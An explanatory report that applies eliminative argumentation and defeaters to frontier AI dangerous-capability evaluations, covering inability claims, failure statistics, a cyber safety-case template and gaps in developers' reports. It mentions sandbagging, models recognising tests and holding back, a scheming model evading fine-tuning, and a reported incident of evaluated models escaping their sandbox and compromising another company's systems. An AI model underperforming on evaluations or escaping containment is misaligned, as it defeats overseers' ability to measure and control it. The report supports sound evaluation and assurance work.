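# Eliminative argumentation and defeaters applied to frontier model evaluation results

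## What is eliminative argumentation, and what does it apply to here?

Eliminative argumentation is a method from safety engineering for working out how much confidence a claim deserves. Engineers write down specific reasons to doubt the claim, called defeaters, and try to remove them one by one with evidence or further argument. Their confidence in the claim grows as they remove defeaters. The method was developed for systems that depend on software, such as medical devices and car electronics. This report applies it to the results of tests for dangerous abilities in frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

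In a hypothetical but typical evaluation, an evaluator gives a model a command line inside a simulated company network and asks it to break into a protected server and copy a file. The model tries ten times and fails each time. This shows that the model failed ten times, but the developer usually wants to draw the much larger conclusion that the model cannot carry out attacks of this kind and that releasing it needs no special precautions.

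Repeated attempts close a little of that gap. At 95% confidence, ten failures in ten independent attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 26%, and a hundred failures in a hundred lower that limit to about 3%. Both figures apply only to the same test run the same way. If a tool the model needed was broken, or it had too little time, or it recognised the test and held back, another thousand failures would not reduce the doubt.

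### Evaluations, thresholds and safety cases

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, usually cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, or the automation of AI research. Some evaluations are sets of questions. Others are long tasks in which the model acts on its own through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Developers hope for low scores on these evaluations, so a bug that lowers the score gives them the result they wanted. On an ordinary benchmark, the same bug would embarrass them and they would track it down.

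Evaluation results matter because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a safety policy that ties precautions to what a model can do. These policies set capability thresholds at which the developer commits to having stronger safeguards in place. A typical threshold is that a model can give a novice serious help towards making a weapon. Evaluations are the main way to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. But an evaluation yields a score on a set of tasks, so somebody has to argue from that score to the harm in the world that the threshold describes.

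A safety case lays out the reasoning that leads from the available evidence to the conclusion that people can safely use a system for a stated purpose. Engineers call it an assurance case when the argument may also be about security or reliability. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) compares an assurance case to a court case, where a lawyer has to explain why fingerprints and witness testimony bear on guilt. For the failed cyber test, the argument would be that the model failed, so it lacks the ability, so releasing it does not give attackers that ability. The middle step is an inability claim, which states that a model lacks the capability needed to cause a given harm.

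People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find support for that conclusion. The standard cautionary example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) quote the inquiry into the crash, which found that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for thirty years, and that writing the safety case had become paperwork. A developer with a planned launch date and a test result of ten failures in ten attempts is in a rather similar position.

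### From Bacon to defeaters

Eliminative argumentation is based on eliminative induction, which Francis Bacon proposed in 1620 as a way to establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false, rather than by collecting instances that agree with it. In the twentieth century the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen built a theory of probability on this idea, calling it Baconian to distinguish it from ordinary, Pascalian probability. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein brought the idea into engineering at the Software Engineering Institute, a US federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They published the framework in 2012 and a short conference paper with a worked example in 2013. By the time of their 2015 technical report, they were calling the method eliminative argumentation.

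What they added to Bacon was a way of generating the doubts. They took it from the study of defeasible reasoning, meaning arguments that are good as far as they go but that new information can overturn. The 2012 report writes such an argument as

*if E then (usually) C, unless R, S, T, …*

where E is the evidence, C the claim, and R, S and T are exceptions, that is, defeaters. The dots belong to the formula. Nobody ever completes the list of exceptions, just as no hazard analysis lists every hazard.

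Exceptions come in three kinds, depending on the part of the argument they attack. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), illustrate them with a stock argument from logic, "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird":

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. Tweety is a penguin.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to think that a piece of evidence is not valid. Tweety is really a bat, so the premise is wrong.
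- An undercutting defeater is a condition under which the premises could be true and the conclusion still in doubt. Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is still a juvenile.

Rebutting and undercutting defeaters are easy to confuse because both weaken the case for a conclusion. The 2012 report illustrates the difference with an argument adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin: Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen. A rebutting defeater would be that Harry has renounced his citizenship, which makes the conclusion false. An undercutting defeater would be that his parents were foreigners with no settled status in Bermuda. His birthplace would then no longer be a reason to believe he is British, though he may have acquired citizenship later by living in the United Kingdom.

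All of these defeaters can apply to the cyber test. If the same model completes a comparable attack in another group's test, the inability claim is false. If evaluators find in the logs that the simulated server was down, the ten failures are not valid evidence. If the server was up and the scoring was correct, but the evaluators gave the model no way to run the code it wrote, the model did fail ten times, but its ability remains unknown. Deliberate underperformance and unrealistic tasks are also undercutting defeaters. They are harder to notice than a crashed server because the record of the test is still accurate, even though it no longer supports the conclusion.

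### The keypad example

Goodenough and colleagues' worked example from 2013 concerns a medical device whose operator types in settings by hand. The claim is "Entry errors caused by keypad design are mitigated". Before collecting any evidence, the engineer asks what would make this claim false. The example names three faults: a finger presses two keys at once, different users read the markings differently, or a single press registers twice, which engineers call key bounce. Each fault is a rebutting defeater and determines part of what the rest of the case has to show.

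Most safety cases don't write down the rule that connects the faults to the claim. Here, the rule is that if the designers have dealt with every identified fault, keypad design will not cause entry errors. Writing it down makes its weakness obvious, because the rule covers only identified faults and someone may have missed one. The diagram, called a confidence map, includes that possibility as an undercutting defeater of the rule.

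The example then follows one branch, the narrower claim that the keypad markings are unambiguous. This claim could be proved false if experts found an ambiguity on inspection, or if users made errors that trace back to the markings. As evidence against both possibilities, the engineer has a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that contain no user errors. An earlier safety case for the device, by the same authors, stopped there. The eliminative version adds doubts about the evidence itself and replaces each general doubt with more specific ones, a process the authors call doubt refinement.

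| Evidence | Remaining doubt | Kind | Eliminated? | Nearest equivalent in the cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review found no ambiguities | The reviewed design is not the current one | Undermining | Yes | The tested model is not the released version |
| Review found no ambiguities | The review process was deficient | Undercutting | Yes | The test procedure was too weak to reveal the ability |
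| Logs contain no user errors | The logs are inaccurate | Undermining | Yes | The scoring or the transcripts are wrong |
| Logs contain no user errors | Too few trials to meet every ambiguity | Undercutting | Yes | Too few attempts |
| Logs contain no user errors | The users were atypical | Undercutting | No | The prompts and tools were unlike a skilled attacker's |
| Logs contain no user errors | The conditions of use were atypical | Undercutting | No | The simulated network was unlike real ones |

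The 2013 paper deals only with the keypad; the right-hand column is an extension of it. The doubt about the review process, for instance, gets its "yes" once the engineer can claim that the reviewers followed accepted practice and nobody sees a credible reason to doubt that claim. In principle one could go on doubting for ever, so the authors stop where they judge that more argument would add no confidence.

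The claim about markings has eight defeaters, but only the six at the ends of the branches count, because more specific defeaters have replaced the two general ones. Four of the six have been eliminated, which Goodenough and colleagues write as 4|6, or "four out of six". In this notation, the Baconian count i|n means that i of the n identified doubts have been eliminated.

The count 4|6 means that four of six doubts have been removed. It is neither a fraction nor a probability, although the 2012 report writes it with a slash, which makes it look like both. It can't be reduced to 2|3, because that would mean one doubt remains, and here two remain. Nor does it mean that the markings are 67% likely to be clear. A count of 0|6 would mean only that nobody has yet removed a reason for doubting the claim, not that the claim is false. A count of 6|6 would mean that every doubt anyone had written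 down was gone, and how much that shows depends a good deal on how hard they had looked. The count also doesn't reflect how much each doubt matters, which is a serious enough objection to need separate treatment. Its inventors put little weight on the number anyway. They care about the residual doubt, meaning the defeaters that remain. Here those are two plain sentences about who used the keypad and in what conditions, which an engineer can act on.

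### What a passed test is worth

Goodenough and colleagues call a successful test result "meaningless" by itself, and a toy program in their 2012 report shows why. The program has four blocks of code, and the claim is that none of them contains an egregious error, defined as one that appears every time the faulty statement runs. At the start there are four doubts, or defeaters, one for each block. A test that runs blocks 1, 2 and 4 without trouble eliminates three of them. Passing the same test again eliminates no more, because it still doesn't run block 3. In the report's terms, a test that eliminates no defeater is irrelevant and cannot raise confidence in any claim.

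Even the elimination of the three doubts is open to further doubts. The check that marked the run as a success might be wrong, the result might come from an older version of the program, the monitor might have misrecorded which blocks ran, and the program might have a fifth block that nobody identified.

For an inability claim, the model's failure is the equivalent of the toy program's passed test. The parallel is not perfect, because a language model behaves differently from run to run, so repeating the cyber test does address one doubt, that the model was unlucky. Once enough runs have mostly removed that doubt, further failures add very little support for the claim.

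The point survives translation into ordinary probability. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite, and they offer as one yardstick a measure due to the statistician I. J. Good:

*log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]*

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence E is if the claim C is true with how probable it is if C is false. In a made-up example, a model without the ability always fails the cyber test, and a model with the ability succeeds in half its attempts. Ten failures are then 1,024 times as probable from the incapable model as from the capable one, which would be very strong evidence of inability. But if there is a one-in-five chance that something in the set-up makes success impossible for any model, the probability of ten failures from a capable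 model rises from about 0.001 to about 0.2, and the ratio falls to about 5. A hundred failures would still leave it at about 5. An engineer who opened the simulated network and proved the task solvable would support the claim more than the ninety extra runs would.

Removing doubts about the set-up does not show that the result supports the conclusion. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) observes that people call evidence "strong" sometimes because it is valid and sometimes because a lot follows from it. His example is static analysis, in which a tool scans code for errors without running it. Even if the tool works perfectly and finds nothing, the result is weak evidence that the system is reliable, because such tools do not detect timing errors, mistaken specifications or a confusing user interface. Similarly, a flawless evaluation is weak evidence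 if it tests the wrong tasks.

Goodenough also lists what an engineer can do when evidence turns up against the claim: fix the system, restrict the claim, show that the apparent counterevidence is mistaken, or leave it unanswered and accept less confidence in the claim. If the model had succeeded in one of its ten attempts, the developer would have the same options. Restricting the claim from "cannot" to "cannot reliably" takes the least effort, so it is worth watching for in evaluation reports.

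### Defeaters as the argument, and defeaters as challenges to it

Eliminative argumentation supports a claim by refuting the reasons to doubt it. Bloomfield and colleagues describe its logic as a double negation. Someone arguing that a system is safe starts with the statement "the system is unsafe", refutes every reason that could make it true, and concludes that the system is not unsafe, and therefore safe. They must refute every reason because any one of them would be enough to make the system unsafe. The original version did not let a claim rest on smaller claims, but Diemert and colleagues relax this rule because a complex claim is easier to argue in pieces.

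Assurance 2.0, the method of Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, starts instead with a positive argument. Evidence supports small claims, which together entail larger ones, up to the top claim that the system is safe. Anyone may attach challenges, called defeaters, to a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. A defeater may begin as no more than a feeling that something is missing. The case is finished only when no credible new information would change the verdict.

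Every claim in the argument is true, false or unsupported, and strict rules determine how a defeater affects it. If the defeater has been refuted, the argument stands as before. If the defeater is true, or nobody has investigated it yet, the claim it targets becomes unsupported, whatever evidence lies beneath that claim. A larger claim is true only when all the claims below it are true, so every claim that depends on the challenged one, including the top claim, also becomes unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues use "unsupported" rather than "false" because inferring danger from a gap in a safety argument would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

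For example, an electrician argues that a new light is OK because the bulb, switch and wiring all work. A sceptic attaches a defeater, the doubt that all three may work today but fail soon. The bulb is a long-life LED, which answers the doubt for the bulb, but nobody has an answer yet for the switch or the wiring. The defeater therefore stays open, and the claim that the light is OK becomes unsupported. The electrician then has to rewrite the case to cover the future as well as the present. The only other way to close a defeater is to accept it as a residual risk, with a written justification that the risk is tolerable in both likelihood and impact.

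Under Assurance 2.0, the two doubts left in eliminative argumentation's count of 4|6 for the keypad would leave the claim about markings unsupported, and with it the claim about entry errors. A reader learns less about how close the case came but gets a much blunter instruction about what to do next. Much of the difference is presentation, since somebody has to decide whether to accept the remaining doubts under either method. But presentation matters when a company is deciding on a release. A developer would find it harder to print "unsupported" in a launch document than 4|6, which could pass for a decent mark.

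Both methods also depend on someone thinking of the right doubts. In their 2024 report, Bloomfield and colleagues do not cover the systematic search for defeaters, which they liken to hazard analysis, a discipline of its own.

### Use in industry

The most concrete account of eliminative argumentation finding real problems comes from BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, reports that the company wrote safety cases for this product in 2010 and in every year from 2012 to 2016, and that each satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, QNX rewrote the argument in eliminative form and found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed, some in the company's procedures and some technical. Several took time to fix, and QNX sent the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, thirteen concession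 requests. In each, it acknowledged a departure from the standard and set out a plan to correct it.

Hobbs credits the wording of the question. QNX requires programmers to publish the results of a static analysis check with any code they submit for review. When asked whether they did this, they had always said yes, and a random audit confirmed it. When asked whether they could think of a time when it had not happened, some said they had been bothered for a while that code revised after a review did not always come with a new check. The concern was too small to report, and nobody had asked about it.

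Another of his examples is closer to AI evaluation. QNX tests the core of its system by injecting faults and observing the response. The engineers looked for reasons to doubt this testing and found one they could not eliminate, which was that the injected faults did not truly represent the random errors that occur in the field. This is the same kind of doubt as the keypad's "atypical conditions", and the company had to change the test because of it.

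The QNX story is limited evidence, because it is a company's four-page account of its own work and has no control. Hobbs grants that an ordinary audit could have found every problem he describes. Another pass with the old method might have caught some of the twenty, and part of the gain may come from asking the question backwards, which needs no special notation. Still, the same product had been through the process six times before, and it is hard to explain twenty problems on the seventh pass by a fresh look alone.

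Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce, of the Canadian consultancy Critical Systems Labs, described using eliminative argumentation on real systems in a 2020 practitioner report. Bloomfield and colleagues, who favour the rival approach, cite it among the reports of successful application. This is good evidence that engineers can build full-sized cases with the method, but consultants' accounts of their own projects cannot show whether the systems became safer than they would have been under another method.

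*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a measurement. Three engineers from the same consultancy and a doctoral student used public documents to write an eliminative case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from its own beams. The argument had 506 nodes and took 91.9 days, a small effort compared with building the protection system, which cost about 200 million dollars. CERN's experts then reviewed the defeaters that the team had found and that the documents did not detail. They confirmed all of them and could add only a few more.

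This is a good result, with some qualifications. Three of the paper's authors work at CERN, the consultancy had audited parts of the same system between 2009 and 2012, and no second team tried a conventional method on the same documents. The paper compared its findings with those documents, so it does not show that CERN's engineers had overlooked any of the problems. The team was also studying a machine with a known design and a short list of ways it could be damaged, chiefly by stray beams and overheating magnets. Frontier models are much less well understood, and no one has a comparably short list of how they can fail.

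## How does a low test score become a claim that a model lacks an ability?

A developer who moves from "the model failed ten times" to "the model is safe to release" makes four inferences. From the evaluator's record of ten failures, the developer infers how well the model really performs on the tasks, then how well it could perform if someone brought out its full ability, then what it could do in the real world, and finally that releasing it creates no unacceptable risk. Each inference needs a rule connecting one claim to the next, and each rule has its own defeaters.

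| Inference | Rule | Typical defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| From recorded score to true performance on the tasks | The record is correct, and there are enough independent runs | Undermining: a tool was broken or the scoring was wrong. Undercutting: too few runs, or runs that repeat one another |
| From true performance to best performance | If the evaluators could not get the model to succeed, nobody else could | Undercutting: weak elicitation, or sandbagging |
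| From best performance to real-world ability | A model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail at the real activity | Undercutting: the tasks are unrepresentative, or there is another route to the harm |
| From real-world ability to acceptable risk | The developer has listed every ability that could lead to severe harm, and the model lacks each one | Undercutting: a missed threat, or an ability the model gains after release |

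The table introduces three terms. Elicitation is getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. Sandbagging is strategic underperformance on an evaluation. A proxy task is a test task that stands in for a real harmful activity.

The table omits rebutting defeaters because they can attack any of the claims directly. The order of the inferences affects how much a developer can still claim when one of them fails. A broken server leaves the developer with no claim at all. If the tasks missed a threat, the low score is still a fact about those tasks, so the developer can make a narrower claim.

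### The cyber template

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues wrote out the whole chain of argument about cyberattacks. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The template uses a hypothetical model to show what a developer would have to argue about a real one.

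The template connects its claims with two kinds of step. Decomposition splits a claim into parts and adds a side-claim that the parts cover the whole claim. Substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to check, and adds a side-claim that the two are similar enough.

The top claim in Goemans and colleagues' argument is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They split it into a claim about conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and a claim about novel ones. The developer can't test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks it relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline.

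Conventional attacks divide further into risk models, each made up of an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In the risk model that the template follows, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks. The claim is that the AI model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience, at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure such as the water supply. Developers need to evaluate at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI model too weak to help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.

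Next, the evaluators substitute capture-the-flag challenges for real infrastructure. In these exercises, the player has to find a hidden string of characters in a target system. One set tests the discovery of weaknesses and another their exploitation. The evaluators set the pass mark by measuring how people at each skill level do on the same tasks, or by asking experts to estimate it. They then choose whether the model works alone, the model works with hints from a human, or people attempt the tasks with the model's help, which is called a human uplift experiment. The bottom of the template contains the results and a further claim that the evaluators drew out the model's abilities as fully as the risk model requires.

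Goemans and colleagues label eight defeaters of their own argument:

- A novel attack could do harm before monitoring catches it, especially if the developer has published the model's weights.
- The developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a model.
- Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of risk models may have gaps.
- Evaluators may pick tasks that the model is bad at.
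- Adding up scores may hide the way that skills combine.
- Attackers may know better elicitation techniques and keep quiet about them.
- Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of success, may fail to bring out an ability, for instance because a state has better examples than the evaluators do.
- A sudden jump in capability could let a scheming model get past fine-tuning.

All eight defeaters undercut a step of reasoning. None is an undermining defeater, such as a crashed server or a faulty scoring script. Goemans and colleagues handle such errors by asking for independent review of the results, which is sensible, but a reviewer who works only from the list of defeaters would not think to check the logs. They also make two claims of completeness without supporting them: that the choice of tasks and the pass mark are all that matters for the adequacy of the proxy, and that weak effort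 and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score. Eliminative argumentation would list a doubt about each, as it did with the possibility of an unidentified fault in the keypad.

As an eliminative argument, the template would start at 0|8. This isn't a flaw, because the template concerns a hypothetical model, so there is no evidence to eliminate any of the eight defeaters. Several of the suggested remedies are rather general. For example, the remedy for secret elicitation techniques is to set "sufficiently conservative" thresholds, but how conservative they need to be depends on how much better the secret techniques are.

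In *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, a summary for a wider audience, AISI considers the argument a good one for systems with low enough capabilities, but thinks confidence in it should fall as test results approach the thresholds. A model that solves none of the easiest tasks can be much more capable than its score suggests without being dangerous, but a single missing tool could be the only reason a model just under the pass mark didn't reach it.

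### Why "cannot" is harder to show than "can"

One genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but the claim that it cannot covers every prompt, tool and kind of further training, including those nobody has tried. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one class of memory errors in a public benchmark. With a better scaffold, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when given several. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

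At the step from proxy task to real world, the asymmetry is reversed. Failure on a proxy test can rule out danger if the real activity requires the skill tested, but a pass proves little because the real activity also requires many other things. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a multiple-choice test on synthesizing a pathogen. Nobody can check whether an amateur with an AI model could build a bioweapon, but evaluators can check whether the model helps the amateur pass the test. An amateur who passes is still a long way from building a weapon, so a pass does not show that the model is dangerous, but it does remove the developer's argument for safety.

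Barnett and Thiergart's rule against upper bounds has exceptions. Sometimes a model's construction is enough to show that it lacks an ability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the trivial example of GPT-2, an early language model whose design and training data show that it cannot process audio. A large enough gap between a model's score and the dangerous level also helps. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which sorts safety arguments into four families and treats inability as the simplest, rates dangerous-capability evaluations as potentially strong evidence when this gap is large. It rates their scalability as weak, because very powerful systems would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

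Developers can also rule out misuse with a weaker claim, about the most an attacker could get out of a model rather than the most it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle support this claim, provided that evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not states, and that the advantage disappears if the weights leak. Clymer and colleagues add that the model must remain incapable while people modify it and build new software around it after release. A test before launch cannot establish that by itself.

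### What a run of failures shows

The statistics of repeated failure concern only the step from recorded score to true performance. Suppose the model succeeds with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that all *n* runs fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper limit on the success rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Any higher success rate would have made an unbroken run of failures less than 5% likely.

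| Failures in a row | Upper limit on success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large *n* the limit is close to 3/*n*, so halving it takes twice as many runs. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) cautions that an observed rate of zero does not prove that the true probability is zero. It also cautions that the formula assumes evaluators fixed the number of runs in advance. If they decide when to stop by looking at the results, they need a different calculation.

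If the model's true success rate is at the limit, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the evaluators did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A hundred failures are therefore weak evidence of safety against someone who can automate a hundred attempts and needs only one to work.

A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety when the dangerous event is rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this for red-team tests, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output. It compares a model whose harm rate is too high with one whose rate is half that. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 prompts without a harmful answer are about 14 times as probable from the safer model. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same record is only 1.3 times as probable, which is very weak evidence that the model is the safer one.

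Kaur also concludes that, for common harms, a clean record is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. At the 1% rate, evaluators would expect about five harmful answers in 520 from the worse model and between two and three from the safer one, so a single harmful answer, like a clean record, favours the safer model. For the broader claim that no method would elicit a rare harmful output, Kaur puts the value of a clean record near zero, however many prompts are used.

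### When the runs are not independent

Suppose the evaluators spread a hundred runs over ten tasks, with ten runs on each. If the model either always solves or never solves each task, nine of the ten runs on a task only repeat the first. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) states the rule that a group of perfectly correlated scores counts as one observation. The evaluators then have ten observations, and the upper limit rises from 3% back to 26%.

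This applies to claims about tasks of that kind in general. For a claim about how often the model would solve one particular task, fresh runs on that task can be independent, and the original formula then holds. Evaluators can easily calculate the limit for one task and report it as if it applied to all tasks of that kind.

Between full independence and pure repetition, statisticians use the design effect:

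*1 + (m − 1)ρ*

where *m* is the number of runs in each group and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective number. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, a hundred runs are worth about 18, and the upper limit is about 15%. Kaur warns that putting this effective number into the formula is only an approximation and prefers a model in which the success rate varies from task to task. For the same figures, that model (a beta-binomial) gives about 10%. Both are several times the 3% that a naive calculation would report.

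*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured the correlation, *ρ*, between ratings when language models rated the same item ten times. The ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More ratings would barely have helped, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*. Rating an item is very different from attacking a network, so these figures may not apply to network attacks, but evaluators who already have ten runs per task can calculate their own.

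The prompts in a skilled human test also depend on one another. If an expert sends a model a hundred prompts, adjusting each after the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed. One good trial can still provide strong evidence. If the expert would elicit the ability from 90% of capable models and wrongly appear to elicit it from only 10% of incapable ones, a failed trial is nine times as probable with an incapable model as with a capable one. To establish the 90% figure, Kaur asks for a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability, on which evaluators can measure how often their procedure finds it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate.

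Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, answer this question with a formal test. The evaluator picks a threshold success rate and assumes that the model reaches it. The evaluator can conclude that the capability is absent at that rate only if the results would be improbable under this assumption. With a threshold of 1% and a 5% risk of error, the model must fail 299 times in a row. Testing ten capabilities creates ten chances to clear a model wrongly, and the simplest correction is to divide the 5% among them. The model must then fail 528 times in a row on each capability.

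Such a test can also fail a model whose true success rate is below the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 0.5%, half the threshold, would have no successes in 299 runs only about 22% of the time. Using more runs and allowing a few successes makes this error less likely. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a procedure that checks the evidence as it comes in and needs up to 40% fewer runs on average when the capability is absent. Applying their tools to published data, they find that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

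### Making developers state their assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations. They list three for an existing model: the evaluators have considered all relevant threats, failure at the proxy tasks implies failure at the dangerous ones, and elicitation was adequate. They add seven more for forecasts about future models, including that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does and that the gap will be long enough for someone to notice them.

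They think developers might be able to justify the three assumptions about existing models when the danger is human misuse. They see no current way to justify them when the danger is a model acting on its own, because such a model might find routes to harm that no human would think of and that do not require the skills that the proxy tasks test.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish the list with a justification for each item, and that outside experts review it. Development would halt if the justifications were inadequate or the evaluations revealed unacceptable danger. Publishing and reviewing the list is close to eliminative argumentation, since "elicitation was adequate" is the negation of a defeater. This mainly requires candour and is not much of a burden. The halt is far more demanding. Barnett and Thiergart hold that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well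 justified, so a regulator who applied their rule strictly might have to stop frontier development straight away. One can accept the list without accepting the halt, because an unjustified assumption only leaves the inability claim "unsupported", in the vocabulary of Assurance 2.0, and how to respond is a separate decision about how much risk to take.

Barnett and Thiergart's list, which they call non-exhaustive, has no item on whether the test worked. The cyber template has the same gap.

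### What the company reports left out

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, June 2025) reviews the evaluations published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its main complaint is that the companies mostly did not explain how their scores led to their conclusions.

Some of the biology scores were high. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat the human expert baseline on three of four tests, and OpenAI called the fourth nearly saturated, meaning almost too easy to separate strong models. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, and did not say what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without a human comparison. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold of concern and repeatedly noted that it was weaker than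 Claude Opus 4. That comparison does not show that Sonnet 4 is safe, because Opus 4 may itself be dangerous.

The cyber sections had similar gaps. OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, but OpenAI did not say what percentage would be worrying. Stein-Perlman grants that Google DeepMind's scores were low enough to suggest safety, but Google DeepMind did not state its thresholds either. On a set of three simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did generally better than an earlier model, which had passed two of them.

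A report can omit a known defeater. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that it no longer considered its test based on LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, a valid "rule-out evaluation", because the model's scores had saturated it. For Claude 4, Anthropic reported that the models were below the threshold on that test but did not repeat the warning. A running list of defeaters would have kept the warning on record as unresolved until somebody answered it.

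None of the readers who replied to the post said they spoke for a company. One went further than Stein-Perlman, saying that Sonnet 4 could already find previously unknown vulnerabilities and that evaluators who could not get it to do so lacked skill. Another defended Anthropic's very high thresholds, arguing that current tests demand little long-term memory and no continuous learning, so a high score means less in practice than it appears to. This is a substantive argument about how proxy tasks relate to real-world ability, and Anthropic could have made it in the report, where outsiders could have checked it.

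Other reviews found gaps in reporting. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit context such as conflicts of interest and the evaluators' level of access to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent releases with the STREAM reporting standard and recommended more transparency where reporting was still limited. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine disclosures gave the information needed to correct for dependence between runs.

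### Where developers still claim inability

OpenAI gave up the inability claim for cyberattacks with GPT-6 Astra, which it placed at the Critical cyber level of its safety policy in September 2026. Developers cannot use the cyber template's top claim, that a model is too weak to add unacceptable risk, for a model at that level. The inability claim had already failed in practice two months earlier for some of OpenAI's models. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026 that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. The intrusion is a rebutting defeater for the claim that those models are unable to break into a company, and a low score on a simulated network can no longer support that claim.

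Clymer and colleagues predicted in 2024 that developers would move from inability arguments to control arguments, and later to arguments that the model can be trusted. A control argument holds that a model cannot cause catastrophe given the restrictions around it. It still includes a claim about inability, because the developer must show that neither the model nor its users can get past those restrictions. Clymer and colleagues structure this claim like an inability argument, with a red team, proxy tasks and elicitation. AISI also expects safety cases built on safeguards to need some claims about inability.

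Even when a model is rated Critical for cyber, other dangers and the cyber abilities of weaker models still need separate arguments. One claim still in use concerns covert capability, a model's ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers the existing tests of this ability weak because models probably recognise that they are being tested, evaluators may not draw out their full ability, and they could plausibly sandbag.

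## Were the tasks, the software and the scoring sound?

A developer's first inference from ten recorded failures, that the model really did fail ten times, can be wrong. A tool may have crashed, a time limit may have cut the model off, or the scoring program may have rejected a correct answer. Doubts like these are undermining defeaters.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound test of an AI agent, a model that acts on its own through tools. Task validity means that a model can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scorer records a success if and only if the model completed the task.

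A claim that a model lacks an ability assumes that a model with the ability would complete the task and that the scorer would record the success. Scaffold bugs, broken tools and overstrict scoring violate these assumptions and lower the score, so a capable model can look harmless. Leaked answers and lenient scoring raise the score by letting a model pass without the ability. An inability claim doesn't require ruling these out, and it is stronger if the score is low in spite of them.

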